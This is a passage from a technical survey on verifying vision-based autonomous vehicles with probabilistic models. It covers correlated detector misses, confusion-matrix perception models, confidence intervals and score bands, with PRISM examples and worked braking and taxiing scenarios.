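*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes the same effect in programs that monitor data for changes. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the first false alarm comes after about 1,000 tests on average. But successive tests share much of their data, so the actual wait was longer, and it grew with the overlap. Engineers who ignore this can end up with a monitor that misses too many real changes.

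The error is more dangerous when an accident needs several misses in a row. Suppose the detector misses 10% of the time and a collision needs three consecutive misses. The probability of three misses is 0.1³ = 0.001 if they are independent, but 0.1 if they always occur together.

A simple Markov chain covers the cases in between. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), which deals with detecting sabotaged models in decentralised learning, uses one with a single correlation parameter $\rho$. In the notation of the detector, with a miss rate of $m$, the chance of a miss is

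$$a = m + (1-m)\rho \ \text{ after a miss, and } \ b = m(1-\rho) \ \text{ after a detection.}$$

The chance of $k$ misses in a row is then $m\,a^{k-1}$. The table uses a miss rate of 0.1.

| Correlation | Miss after a miss | Three misses in a row | No miss in 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.030 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.067 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.90 |

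All four detectors miss 10% of frames, so a test on single frames would give them the same result. With a correlation of 0.8, three misses in a row are 67 times as likely as under independence, and 30 frames without a miss are about 12 times as likely. Assuming independence can therefore make the estimated probability of an "until" property too high or too low, because "until" combines both kinds of condition.

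Correlation between misses makes a much larger difference over longer runs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped car. The moving car's tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. With a miss rate of 0.1, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴ if misses are independent, but 0.0076 if their correlation is 0.8.

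### How far a small error can grow

Even without such dependence, small errors in the transition probabilities can accumulate over a long run. Total variation distance measures the error of one step. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next states. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, the probability of any requirement over $T$ steps is off by at most

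$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

This bound comes from comparing a run of the real process with a run of the model, both started from the same state. The next-state distributions of the process and the model overlap by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so we can draw the two next states jointly, making them agree with at least that probability. If they agree, the same argument applies to the next step. The two runs therefore stay identical for all $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. The requirement can hold in one run and fail in the other only if the runs differ at some step.

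For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 0.45 over 30 steps and 0.998 over 300, which is useless. To keep the bound at 0.05 over 300 steps, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.00017. This is harder with several propositions. If each of five independent propositions can be off by 0.02, the distribution for a single frame can be off by almost 0.10, and the bound for 30 frames rises to 0.95.

The worst case occurs when every error goes in the same direction and a single wrong step decides the outcome. Suppose a cut-off sets the probability of a face to 0 in each of 30 frames, but the real probability is 0.02 in each frame, independent of the others. The model gives "always no face" a probability of 1, while the real probability is 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, so the error equals the bound.

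Often the error is much smaller. If the model uses 0.10 where the real probability is 0.12, it gives "always" a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.02. Errors can also partly cancel when some scores are too high and others are too low.

But $\varepsilon$ has to bound the error after every possible history, which calibration on single frames doesn't guarantee. In the table's third row, a model that uses a miss probability of 0.10 for every frame has the right overall miss rate. After a miss, however, the real chance of another is 0.82, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.72. So dependence between frames can make the bound useless even when every single-frame probability is correct.

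### How long do detectors stay wrong?

The best measurement of this problem comes from a classifier. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested a traffic-sign network on series of ten images taken as a car approached a sign. The network misclassified 7.89% of the images. A majority vote over the images so far reduced the error to 3.69% by the tenth image.

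The vote fails only if at least five of the ten images are wrong. If the errors were independent, this would happen about 0.06% of the time at this error rate. The observed failure rate is more than 60 times as high.

Groß and colleagues also compared ways of estimating the probability that the vote is wrong. The last column shows how much of the calibration loss comes from underestimates.

| Estimate of the error probability | Brier score | Overconfidence |
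|---|---|---|
| From the latest image only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product over all images | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest of all images | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Highest of all images | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Fitted to features of the series | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product's overconfidence is about 140 times that of the latest image alone, although its Brier score is slightly better. Groß and colleagues attribute this to conditions that stay the same or change slowly, so that the network repeats its mistakes. Part of the overconfidence comes from the formula, because the product is the probability that all the images are wrong, while the vote can fail with only half of them wrong. The test may also overstate the dependence between errors somewhat, because they added rain, haze and dirt artificially and kept most of these effects constant within a series, though on a real road these effects would rarely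 change much in so short a time either.

Detectors can also fail for just a frame or two. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that they often lose an object in the next frame even when little has moved. *Albireo* (2026) uses the term "detector flicker" for a brief miss of a visible object, and lists motion blur, partial occlusion and changes in lighting among the causes.

Tracking software can turn a detector's flicker into a longer gap. Some trackers drop an object after one miss, then require several new detections before reporting it again. *Albireo* avoids this by keeping an object that was recently detected with high confidence through up to two consecutive misses. An engineer modeling what the car's controller receives should therefore measure persistence after the tracker, because measurements on the detector's raw boxes could overestimate or underestimate it.

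*Following the Flow* (2026) studies the detection of small objects with event cameras, which record changes in brightness. For each object, it measures the longest run of misses as a share of the time the object is present. This reveals long gaps that an average detection rate would hide. A Markov chain instead needs the probability of a miss after a miss, which an engineer can estimate from the same sequences of hits and misses.

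The effect on driving can be large. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) replaced a simulated car's perception with a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed". They varied the overall detection rate and the average time spent in a state, up to ten seconds. When the car followed another vehicle, raising the detection rate above about 75% prevented no further collisions. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

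The result was different in a scenario with a jaywalking pedestrian. The simulated system detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost track and treated the pedestrian as a new object. When this happened often, the car couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed and failed to brake. Short, frequent errors can therefore be harmless in one scenario and dangerous in another. Piazzoni and colleagues chose these error patterns by hand, so the experiments show how much persistence can matter but don't measure how persistent real errors are.

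### Giving the model a memory

One remedy is to make the probability of a miss depend on the previous frame. The braking chain needs no new states for this, because the car reaches Near only after a miss. The engineer sets the detection probability to 0.9 in Far and to a lower value in Near. With a correlation of 0.5 between frames, the value in Near is 0.45, and the probability of a collision rises from 0.01 to 0.055.

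A video automaton also has the states it needs, but its transition probabilities would have to depend on the previous frame's state. With ten propositions, each frame would need up to 1,024 × 1,024 transition probabilities (over a million) instead of 1,024. The detector's score for the new frame doesn't provide these probabilities, so someone has to estimate them from labelled sequences or make further assumptions.

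A model with memory between frames can largely remove the dependence on frame rate. In the clip with a 0.01 chance of a face in each frame, if the correlation between frames one second apart is 0.5, the correlation between neighbouring frames at ten frames per second is 0.5 to the power of 1/10, or about 0.93. The table gives the probability of "always no face" over 30 seconds.

| Frames per second | Independent frames | With memory |
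|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.0001 | 0.81 |

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) estimated such chains from data. They ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes from nuScenes, and counted how often objects went from detected to missed and back. They fitted a separate chain for each combination of zone around the car and visibility level. With four visibility levels and zones 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, covering the area out to 50 metres takes 240 chains. Some combinations had little data, so the fit also used data from neighbouring zones.

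Each step in these chains lasts half a second because the labels came twice a second, so the engineer has to convert the probabilities for a faster camera. The chains also produce no false detections, so they can't show how often a car would brake for an object that isn't there.

A model that remembers only the previous frame isn't enough if the cause of the error never goes away. Suppose a detector always misses one car in twenty because of its paint and misses the others in 5% of frames, independently. It misses 9.75% of the time overall. The chance of 14 misses in a row is 0.05, almost entirely due to the cars it always misses. A two-state chain fitted to the same data gives 0.00003, because it assumes the same chance of detection after every miss, however many came before.

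Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose handling this with a template for a safety argument that splits errors by cause and uses a separate formula for each cause to get from single frames to sequences. In their example, a car waiting to turn left incorrectly estimates the position of an oncoming car. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but an error caused by the oncoming car's reflective surface recurs in every frame. An engineer can represent a lasting cause in a Markov chain by adding a random choice at the start, such as "difficult paint" with probability 0.05, and recording the result in every later state. This requires knowing the causes, how common they are and how often the detector fails under each. Errors from unidentified causes remain averaged into the overall error rate.

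### An exponent instead of a memory

Santa Cruz, Cherian and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Temporal Compositions of Actions Using Probabilistic Automata*, tried a simpler correction. Their system recognises sequences of actions, such as getting into a car and then driving while talking on the phone. For each frame, it multiplies the classifier's probabilities for the separate actions, raises the product to a power $\gamma$ to compensate for dependence, and rescales the results to sum to one.

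Raising a frame's product of scores to a power $\gamma$ can't represent dependence within the frame, because the result is still a product. It is equivalent to temperature scaling each action's score with $T = 1/\gamma$. For example, if two actions always occur together and each has probability 0.9, their joint probability is 0.9, but multiplying gives 0.81. With $\gamma = 0.5$, each probability falls to 0.75 and the product falls to 0.56, which is further from 0.9. The exponent may still improve recognition by making the system less sensitive to confident mistakes in single frames.

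Santa Cruz and colleagues also take the $n$-th root of the final probability for a video with $n$ frames. If a proposition scores 0.99 in every frame, the result for "always" is then 0.99 at any frame rate. This makes videos of different lengths easier to compare, but the result is a per-frame average and no longer the probability that the whole video satisfies the description.

### Calibrating the final probability

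The engineer can also leave the automaton as it is and recalibrate its output by computing the satisfaction probability for many labelled clips, then fitting a map from these probabilities to the fraction of clips that satisfy the formula. The map corrects for the average effect of dependence, so the engineer doesn't have to model it. Yang and colleagues' check of precision in twenty bands is a test of this kind, whereas NeuS-V's final score only ranks videos.

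The series-based method of Groß and colleagues, which did best in their comparison, works in a similar way. A decision tree sorts the series into groups by features such as the share of images that agree with the vote and the total confidence of those images. The method then uses labelled series to estimate how often the vote is wrong in each group.

A single map for the satisfaction probability has less information to use. "Always no face" gets 0.05 if each of 300 frames has probability 0.99, and also if one frame has probability 0.05 and the rest are certain. The map must give both clips the same value, even though the second almost certainly breaks the rule and the first may well satisfy it, since its true probability can be as high as 0.99. Adding the number of frames and the lowest single-frame probability as inputs would separate these two clips but would require more labels.

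Each label now covers a whole clip, so 400 labelled clips give the same margin of about 0.05 that 400 labelled boxes gave before. The map may also fail for a different formula, clip length or frame rate, which is a problem for a search tool whose users write their own formulas. Rare accidents require even more data. Supporting a claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 drives end in a collision takes about 3,000 independent collision-free drives. Someone who has recorded that many drives can estimate the collision rate directly, without a model checker.

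## Can measured error rates replace the scores, and what do they guarantee?

Engineers can usually collect thousands of labelled images more easily than they can record thousands of independent drives. From the images they can build a perception model, a table of how often the detector gives each output in each true state. The model of the taxiing plane used such a table in place of the camera and the network, and the braking chain can use one too.

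### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Suppose an engineer has labelled frames from both distances in the braking example, with and without a pedestrian in the lane:

| True state | Reported | Not reported | Frequency of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far, pedestrian | 140 | 60 | 0.70 |
| Near, pedestrian | 190 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Far, empty lane | 8 | 392 | 0.02 |
| Near, empty lane | 4 | 396 | 0.01 |

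This is a confusion matrix with separate rows for each distance. Its first two rows replace the single value of p in the PRISM file:

```
const double far_hit  = 0.70;   // 140 of 200
const double near_hit = 0.95;   // 190 of 200
  [] s=0 -> far_hit:(s'=2)  + 1-far_hit:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> near_hit:(s'=2) + 1-near_hit:(s'=3);
```

The car collides only if the detector misses at both distances, which has probability 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. The last two rows give a similar chain for an empty lane, where the car brakes needlessly with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.03.

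The confidence scores no longer appear in the model, but the score threshold still affects it, and the best threshold depends on the requirement for the whole car. Suppose the car must brake when a pedestrian is in the lane and only then. Lowering the threshold raises recall, but it can also cause more false alarms. If it raises the first two frequencies to 0.90 and 0.99 and the last two to 0.15 and 0.10, the effect on the requirement depends on whether a pedestrian is present. With a pedestrian in the lane, the probability of a collision falls from 0.015 to 0.001, so the car is more likely to meet the requirement. Without one, the probability of needless braking rises from 0.03 to 0.235, so the car is less likely to meet it. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every frame has perfect recall, but it would keep the car from moving.

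Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) developed this approach in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. According to Cleaveland and colleagues, the paper's confusion matrix varies with distance and is fitted to data from the system's own perception.

### A plane on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues built their model of the taxiing plane from 11,108 labelled images. They divided the plane's distance from the centre line into five classes and its heading into three. TaxiNet classified distance correctly for 62% of the images and heading for 70%. The table shows the heading counts, with the resulting transition probabilities in brackets.

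| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

In the PRISM model, a controller steers the plane according to the estimates, and the plane moves to a new position and heading. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

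The plane can break the second requirement in two steps. It starts on the centre line, heading straight, but the network often estimates that it is heading left, so the controller turns it right. With the probabilities in the model's code, the first step is a right turn in about 27% of cases. The plane is then heading right, which the network estimates correctly only about half the time. If the network again estimates "on the centre line, heading left", the controller turns the plane further right, past the limit. After a first right turn, the probability of a second is 0.037, so the plane has about a 1% chance (0.27 × 0.037) of breaking the requirement within two steps. This calculation treats errors in distance and heading as independent, a simplification from Păsăreanu and colleagues' model.

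They also added a run-time guard, which checks each image before the controller uses the estimate. The guard applies rules extracted from the network, which use its internal values to predict when an estimate will be off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image triggers a rule, the system takes another image, and aborts after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed the check. Among these, the network recognised a right heading 63% of the time, up from 52%, and the risk in the two-step example falls from 1% to about 0.4%.

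Păsăreanu and colleagues report a very small probability of aborting, but their model assumes that each new image passes with probability 0.821, regardless of whether the last one passed. Under that assumption, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.6%. If a low sun causes the first failure, it will probably cause the next two as well, and the probability of three failures could be close to 18%, the probability of a single failure.

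The zero in the table is also risky. In 2,101 images of a plane heading left, the network never estimated that it was heading right, so the model treats this mistake as impossible. The mistake is one of the few that would make the controller turn a left-heading plane further left, past the limit. If the images are independent, a true rate as high as 0.14% for this mistake would still produce none in 5% of samples of this size.

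Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they left out transitions that never occurred in the data, such as this one. FACT was also slow. It could not go beyond 4 time steps within a two-hour limit, while PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps when it used the frequencies as exact probabilities.

### How many labelled images are enough?

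A frequency from a finite sample is only an estimate. In the braking example, the detector missed 10 of the 200 pedestrians at Near, but its true miss rate could be higher or lower than 0.05. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. Here the 95% interval runs from 0.024 to 0.090. There would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 10 or fewer misses in 200 if the true rate were 0.090, and the same chance of seeing 10 or more if it were 0.024.

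The 60 misses at Far give an interval of about 0.24 to 0.37. The probability of a collision can then be anywhere from 0.6% (0.24 × 0.024) to 3.3% (0.37 × 0.090), compared with the single estimate of 1.5%. Since each interval fails to contain the true rate up to 5% of the time, the engineer can be only 90% confident that both are right.

Very low error rates need far more data, even if the detector makes no mistakes in the test. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs this chance to be at most 5% when $p = 0.0001$:

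$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

The test therefore needs about 30,000 samples without an error. If one error occurs, it needs about 47,000. A detector that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail, and even one with half the permitted error rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 samples without an error.

A camera running at 30 frames per second records 30,000 frames in 17 minutes, but these frames are far from independent because errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. The engineer also needs enough samples for each state in the model. If the model has 20 states and the claims for all 20 must hold together with 95% confidence, each state needs about 60,000 error-free samples, for a total of 1.2 million.

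A perception model can reduce the number of test frames needed if misses at Far and Near are independent. If the miss rate is below 1% at each distance, the braking chain multiplies the two rates and gives a collision probability below 1 in 10,000. To support both miss-rate claims together with 95% confidence, the engineer needs only 368 error-free frames at each distance, 736 in all. Those frames provide no evidence about independence unless the engineer has recorded which ones show the same approach.

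### When the error rate changes within a state

Cleaveland and colleagues built a perception model that accounts for sampling error and for the error from dividing distance into bins, which more data can't remove. A detector usually finds an obstacle more often as the car gets closer, but a model checker needs a finite number of states. The engineer therefore divides the distance into bins and gives each bin one detection probability, although the real probability changes across the bin.

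They demonstrate this with a synthetic detector that finds an obstacle $x$ metres away with probability

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.1(x-35)}}.$$

The true probability is 0.62 at 30 metres, 0.50 at 35 and 0.38 at 40. With 10,000 images spread evenly between 30 and 40 metres, a 95% interval for the bin's average runs from about 0.49 to 0.51. The true probabilities at both ends of the bin lie well outside this interval. Collecting more images would narrow it, so it would contain the true probability at even fewer distances.

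To fix this, Cleaveland and colleagues widen each Clopper–Pearson interval. They fit a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve like the one above, to all the data and find the difference $\delta$ between the curve's highest and lowest values in each bin. They then subtract $\delta$ from the lower end of the bin's interval and add it to the upper end. In this example $\delta$ is about 0.245, so the widened interval runs from 0.245 to 0.755.

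Narrow bins need little widening but contain fewer images. The table shows this trade-off for a bin centred on 35 metres, with 1,000 images per metre and a 95% interval for that bin alone.

| Bin width | Images in bin | Sampling error | $\delta$ | Total on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
| 2 m | 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 m | 500 | 0.045 | 0.012 | 0.057 |
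| 0.1 m | 100 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.104 |

The widened intervals become the transition probabilities of an interval MDP. The rest of the model describes the brakes and the car's motion without probabilities. A car in a given range of distances and speeds may move to several other ranges, depending on exactly where in that range it started. The model checker checks all of them.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, the true probability of meeting the requirement lies between the lowest and highest values that the model checker computes. For a single bin, the Clopper–Pearson interval contains the average detection probability, except for a small chance of error. If the detection probability changes by at most $\delta$ across the bin, no point differs from the average by more than $\delta$, so the interval widened by $\delta$ at each end contains the detection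 probability at every point. To cover all the bins together, they use a stricter confidence level for each. With 20 bins, a level of 99.75% per bin keeps the total chance of failure to at most 5%. If all the intervals are right, the interval MDP includes the real system's behaviour.

The proof assumes that $\delta$ is at least as large as the real change within each bin, but $\delta$ comes from a fitted curve. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this assumption largely held in their case studies and leave the theory behind it to future work. It could easily fail for a real detector. Suppose a detector finds 90% of obstacles at most distances but only 30% between 20 and 21 metres, because of a reflection. The average for a bin from 20 to 25 metres is 0.78. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so the fitted curve would be almost flat, and the interval would stay close to 0.78, far above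 the real rate of 0.30 between 20 and 21 metres.

### A test with YOLO11

In the CARLA simulator, Cleaveland and colleagues collected detection data at a constant 6 metres per second. They then tested the braking system separately, starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. Its 330 crashes in 500 runs put the true probability of safety between 0.30 and 0.38, with 95% confidence. They compared four ways of building the perception model:

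| Perception model | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain frequencies | Failed except with very narrow bins | Failed at every bin width |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals without widening | Failed except with very narrow bins | Failed except with narrow bins |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve | Close to the result with the true probabilities | Failed with narrow bins |
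| Widened intervals | Contained the true value at every bin width | Contained the true value at every bin width |

The first method follows Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray. The logistic curve did well on the synthetic detector because that detector's true probabilities follow such a curve exactly, while YOLO11's don't. The widened intervals also depend on this kind of curve, through $\delta$, but $\delta$ was larger than necessary in these tests, which leaves room for some error in the curve. In the bin from 30 to 40 metres, half of $\delta$ would have been enough, because the average lies in the middle. In the synthetic test, 70% of $\delta$ was enough to contain the true value. The widened intervals give a wide range of possible results, especially with large bins, which makes it harder to show that a safe car is safe.

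The test is encouraging because the braking runs were separate from the detection data. However, it covers one obstacle, a red Toyota Prius, and the 181,000 images come from 500 drives. In a 5-metre bin, each drive contributes eight or nine images taken within a second. If the detector nearly always gives the same result for all of them, the bin has about 500 independent observations rather than 4,300, and its interval should be about three times as wide. The extra slack may have made up for this dependence in CARLA, but the proof doesn't cover it.

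### Taking the model to a new place

Intervals from one town guarantee nothing about another, where the detector may be worse. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address this by attaching a second probability to the safety claim. They start with an interval MDP built from Clopper–Pearson intervals, which gives a nested guarantee for the original environment:

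$$P_{\text{data}}\bigl[\,P_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\beta\,\bigr] \ge 1-\alpha$$

The inner probability is over drives, and the inner claim is that at least a fraction $1-\beta$ of them are safe. The outer probability is over the data used to build the model. If the engineer repeated the whole procedure many times with new data, the inner claim would be true in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the repetitions.

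For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new labelled data and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. The Bayesian calculation starts from a uniform distribution over the possible error rates, updates it with the new counts, and finds how much of the updated distribution falls inside the intervals. The result, $1-\gamma$, replaces $1-\alpha$ as the outer probability.

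In the braking example, an interval of 0.7 to 0.95 for p guaranteed a probability of at least 0.91 for "always no collision". Suppose the detector finds 40 of 50 pedestrians in a new town. The updated distribution gives a probability of 0.93 that the detection rate there lies between 0.7 and 0.95, so the engineer can be 93% sure that the guarantee of 0.91 still applies. If the detector finds only 28 of 50 in fog, the probability that the guarantee applies falls to about 2%. The table shows how the choice of interval affects the guarantee and the probability that it applies in the new town.

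| Interval for p | Guaranteed probability of no collision | Probability that the interval holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.998 |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

A wider interval is more likely to contain the true error rate but gives a weaker guarantee. Peper and colleagues found this trade-off in both of their case studies.

The engineer could also use these labels to build a new model for the town. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 40 detections in 50 frames has a lower bound of 0.66, which gives a guarantee of about 0.89. Building a new model is simpler when the model is small. Checking the old model avoids building and solving a large one again, and it shows how well an existing guarantee carries over.

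A real model has many states, each with its own value of $1-\gamma$. Peper and colleagues take the median of these values because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. The median is hard to justify for a safety claim because it can be 0.9 even if the detector is far outside its intervals in 40% of the states, which may include the distances where the car has to brake. Peper and colleagues describe the lowest value as a conservative alternative, but even that isn't strict enough if all the intervals have to hold at once. With 576 states, each with an independent probability of 0.99, the probability that all the intervals hold is 0.003.

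In their first case study, which has 576 states, a simulated agent has to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.58 in the validation test, although the agent succeeded in every run in the original environment. For four new datasets from the same environment, the median $1-\gamma$ was between 0.65 and 0.78. Shifting the position estimates by 2.45 units or more reduced the success rate to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and $1-\gamma$ was zero in all ten cases.

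This test separates unchanged environments from badly changed ones, but a much simpler test could probably do that too. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, where an engineer would most need help, because they couldn't tell whether these should count as inside or outside the model.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the size of the states. In a separate test on the same task, states 1 unit wide gave a guaranteed success probability of 0.036, and states half as wide gave 0.9998. A low guarantee may therefore mean only that the model is too coarse.

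In the second case study, a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy images. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top was 0.9991 from two of the starting points. At both, the car was already close to the goal and moving at or near its top speed, so these results provide little evidence about the harder part of the task.

### Separate error rates for light and dark

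An engineer who knows which conditions the system will meet can use a separate confusion matrix for each condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading class correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones.

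Using a single matrix for all images assumes that the lighting is drawn independently at each step, although darkness usually lasts. Suppose half of all approaches in the braking example are bright, with a miss rate of 0.02, and half are dark, with a miss rate of 0.38. The pooled miss rate is 0.20, which gives a collision probability of 0.20² = 0.04. The true probability is 0.0004 on bright approaches and 0.144 on dark ones, an average of 0.072. Pooling therefore underestimates the average risk, and underestimates the risk in the dark even more.

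Watson and colleagues divide a journey into stretches of 20 time steps, each either bright or dark throughout. For each kind of stretch and each starting state, PRISM computes the probability of an error and the probability of finishing in each other state. These results form a summary consisting of a vector $b$ of error probabilities and a matrix $A$ of finishing probabilities. For two stretches in a row, the error probabilities are

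$$b_1 + A_1 b_2.$$

Their example summary has two states. A stretch that starts in state 1 ends in an error with probability 0.2, in state 1 with probability 0.6 and in state 2 with probability 0.2. One that starts in state 2 ends in an error with probability 0.1. Two consecutive stretches starting in state 1 lead to an error with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. The summaries for both TaxiNet stretches and the three stretches of a second case study took about seven minutes to compute, and combining them into longer journeys takes hardly any time.

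The table gives the error probability assuming that the plane starts on the centre line, heading straight, at least 90% of the time, and in the worst starting state otherwise.

| Light | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled matrix for both stretches | 0.307 |

The pooled result is ten times the correct value for a journey in bright light and just over half the correct value for one in the dark. An operator who saw only the pooled result might reject the system altogether, when it could be better to allow it in daylight.

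The order of the conditions is often unknown. Watson and colleagues therefore also look for a condition on the plane's possible states that is true before each stretch and still true after it. If every kind of stretch has an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$ under this condition, the error probability over $k$ stretches in any order is at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

One condition found for bright stretches alone had $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which limits the error probability over ten stretches to about 0.10. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, $\varepsilon$ was 0.306, and the limit is 0.84 after five stretches.

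The second case study is a model racing car that senses the track with lidar. Each kind of track segment is a separate condition. The error probability was 0.338 for four left turns in a row and 0.069 for four right turns, from similarly favourable starting positions. Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute numbers "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified, but a designer can still use the comparison to see which part of the track to work on.

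All these results use plain frequencies without intervals. Dividing the data increases sampling error. TaxiNet's 15 combinations of distance and heading, under two light conditions, leave an average of 370 images for each row of the matrices. If a mistake never occurs in 370 independent images, its true rate could still be about 0.8%. An engineer could combine the separate matrices with interval MDPs, but the intervals would be wide without more data for the rare combinations.

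### What more labels can't fix

Confidence intervals account for random variation in sampling, but not for sampling from the wrong population. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images are independent draws from the distribution the plane will meet, which never changes. In CARLA, the images came from a car moving more slowly than the one in the braking test. The difference did no harm as far as the results show, but on a real road a faster car could produce more blurred images.

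The model's state must also include everything that affects the detector for more than a moment. Otherwise, the model checking result can be wrong even if the error rate measured for each state is right. Watson and colleagues explicitly assume that the light and the plane's discrete position fully determine the probabilities of the network's estimates.

Suppose the braking chain records only distance, but 20% of pedestrians wear dark coats. The detector misses 42% of these at each look and 2% of the others, so its overall miss rate is 10% at both distances. The chain gives a collision probability of 0.10² = 0.01. The true value is 0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02², or about 0.036. More labelled frames would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.10.

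An interval MDP can still give a valid bound if its intervals cover the differences between pedestrians as well as the sampling error. After a miss at Far, the pedestrian is probably wearing a dark coat, and the chance of another miss rises to 0.36. An interval of 0.02 to 0.42 for the miss rate includes this value, so the worst-case collision probability of 0.42² = 0.18 is a valid bound, but it is five times the true value of 0.036. Adding the coat to the state recovers the true value, but this works only for known causes, as with the car paint in the earlier example.

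## Can scores be used at run time without being read as probabilities?

Adding a pedestrian's coat to the model's state helps only if someone has identified coats as a factor in detection. A confidence score can help even when nobody has identified the cause, because detectors often give lower scores to pedestrians who are hard to see. The car can react differently to high and low scores even if their values don't match any frequency, as long as the engineer has measured how often high and low scores occur.

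### Three bands instead of a number

Suppose the engineer takes the highest pedestrian score in the lane and sorts it into three bands: low (below 0.3, or no box), middle (0.3 to 0.7) and high (above 0.7). Labelled frames give these counts:

| True state | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 20 (0.10) | 60 (0.30) | 120 (0.60) |
| Empty lane | 900 (0.90) | 90 (0.09) | 10 (0.01) |

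The band is now an observation, and the numbers in brackets are its probabilities given the true state. The car can use a different action for each band. In Far, it brakes for a high score, slows down for a middle one and drives on for a low one. Slowing down gives it one extra look before it reaches Near. At that extra look and in Near, it brakes for a middle or high score. With a pedestrian in the lane and Slow as state 4, the PRISM commands are:

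```
  [] s=0 -> 0.6:(s'=2) + 0.3:(s'=4) + 0.1:(s'=1);  // high, middle, low
  [] s=4 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=1);               // extra look
  [] s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);               // last look
```

The probability of a collision is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.013. The table compares this rule with two that use a single threshold at both distances.

| Rule | Collision with a pedestrian present | Needless stop on an empty lane |
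|---|---|---|
| Brake only for a high score | 0.160 | 0.020 |
| Brake for a middle or high score | 0.010 | 0.190 |
| Use all three bands | 0.013 | 0.117 |

Using three bands avoids over a third of the needless stops that the more cautious threshold causes, but slightly raises the risk of collision. These results don't depend on the scores being calibrated. If the detector returned the square of every score, the engineer could square the band limits too, and the counts would stay the same. A car that maintains a belief state about the lane can use the same counts to update it, since a high score is 60 times as common with a pedestrian as without one, and a middle score is 3.3 times as common.

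The model still treats the looks as independent. Finer bands also need more labels, since ten bands would leave an average of 20 pedestrian frames in each.

### DeepDECS

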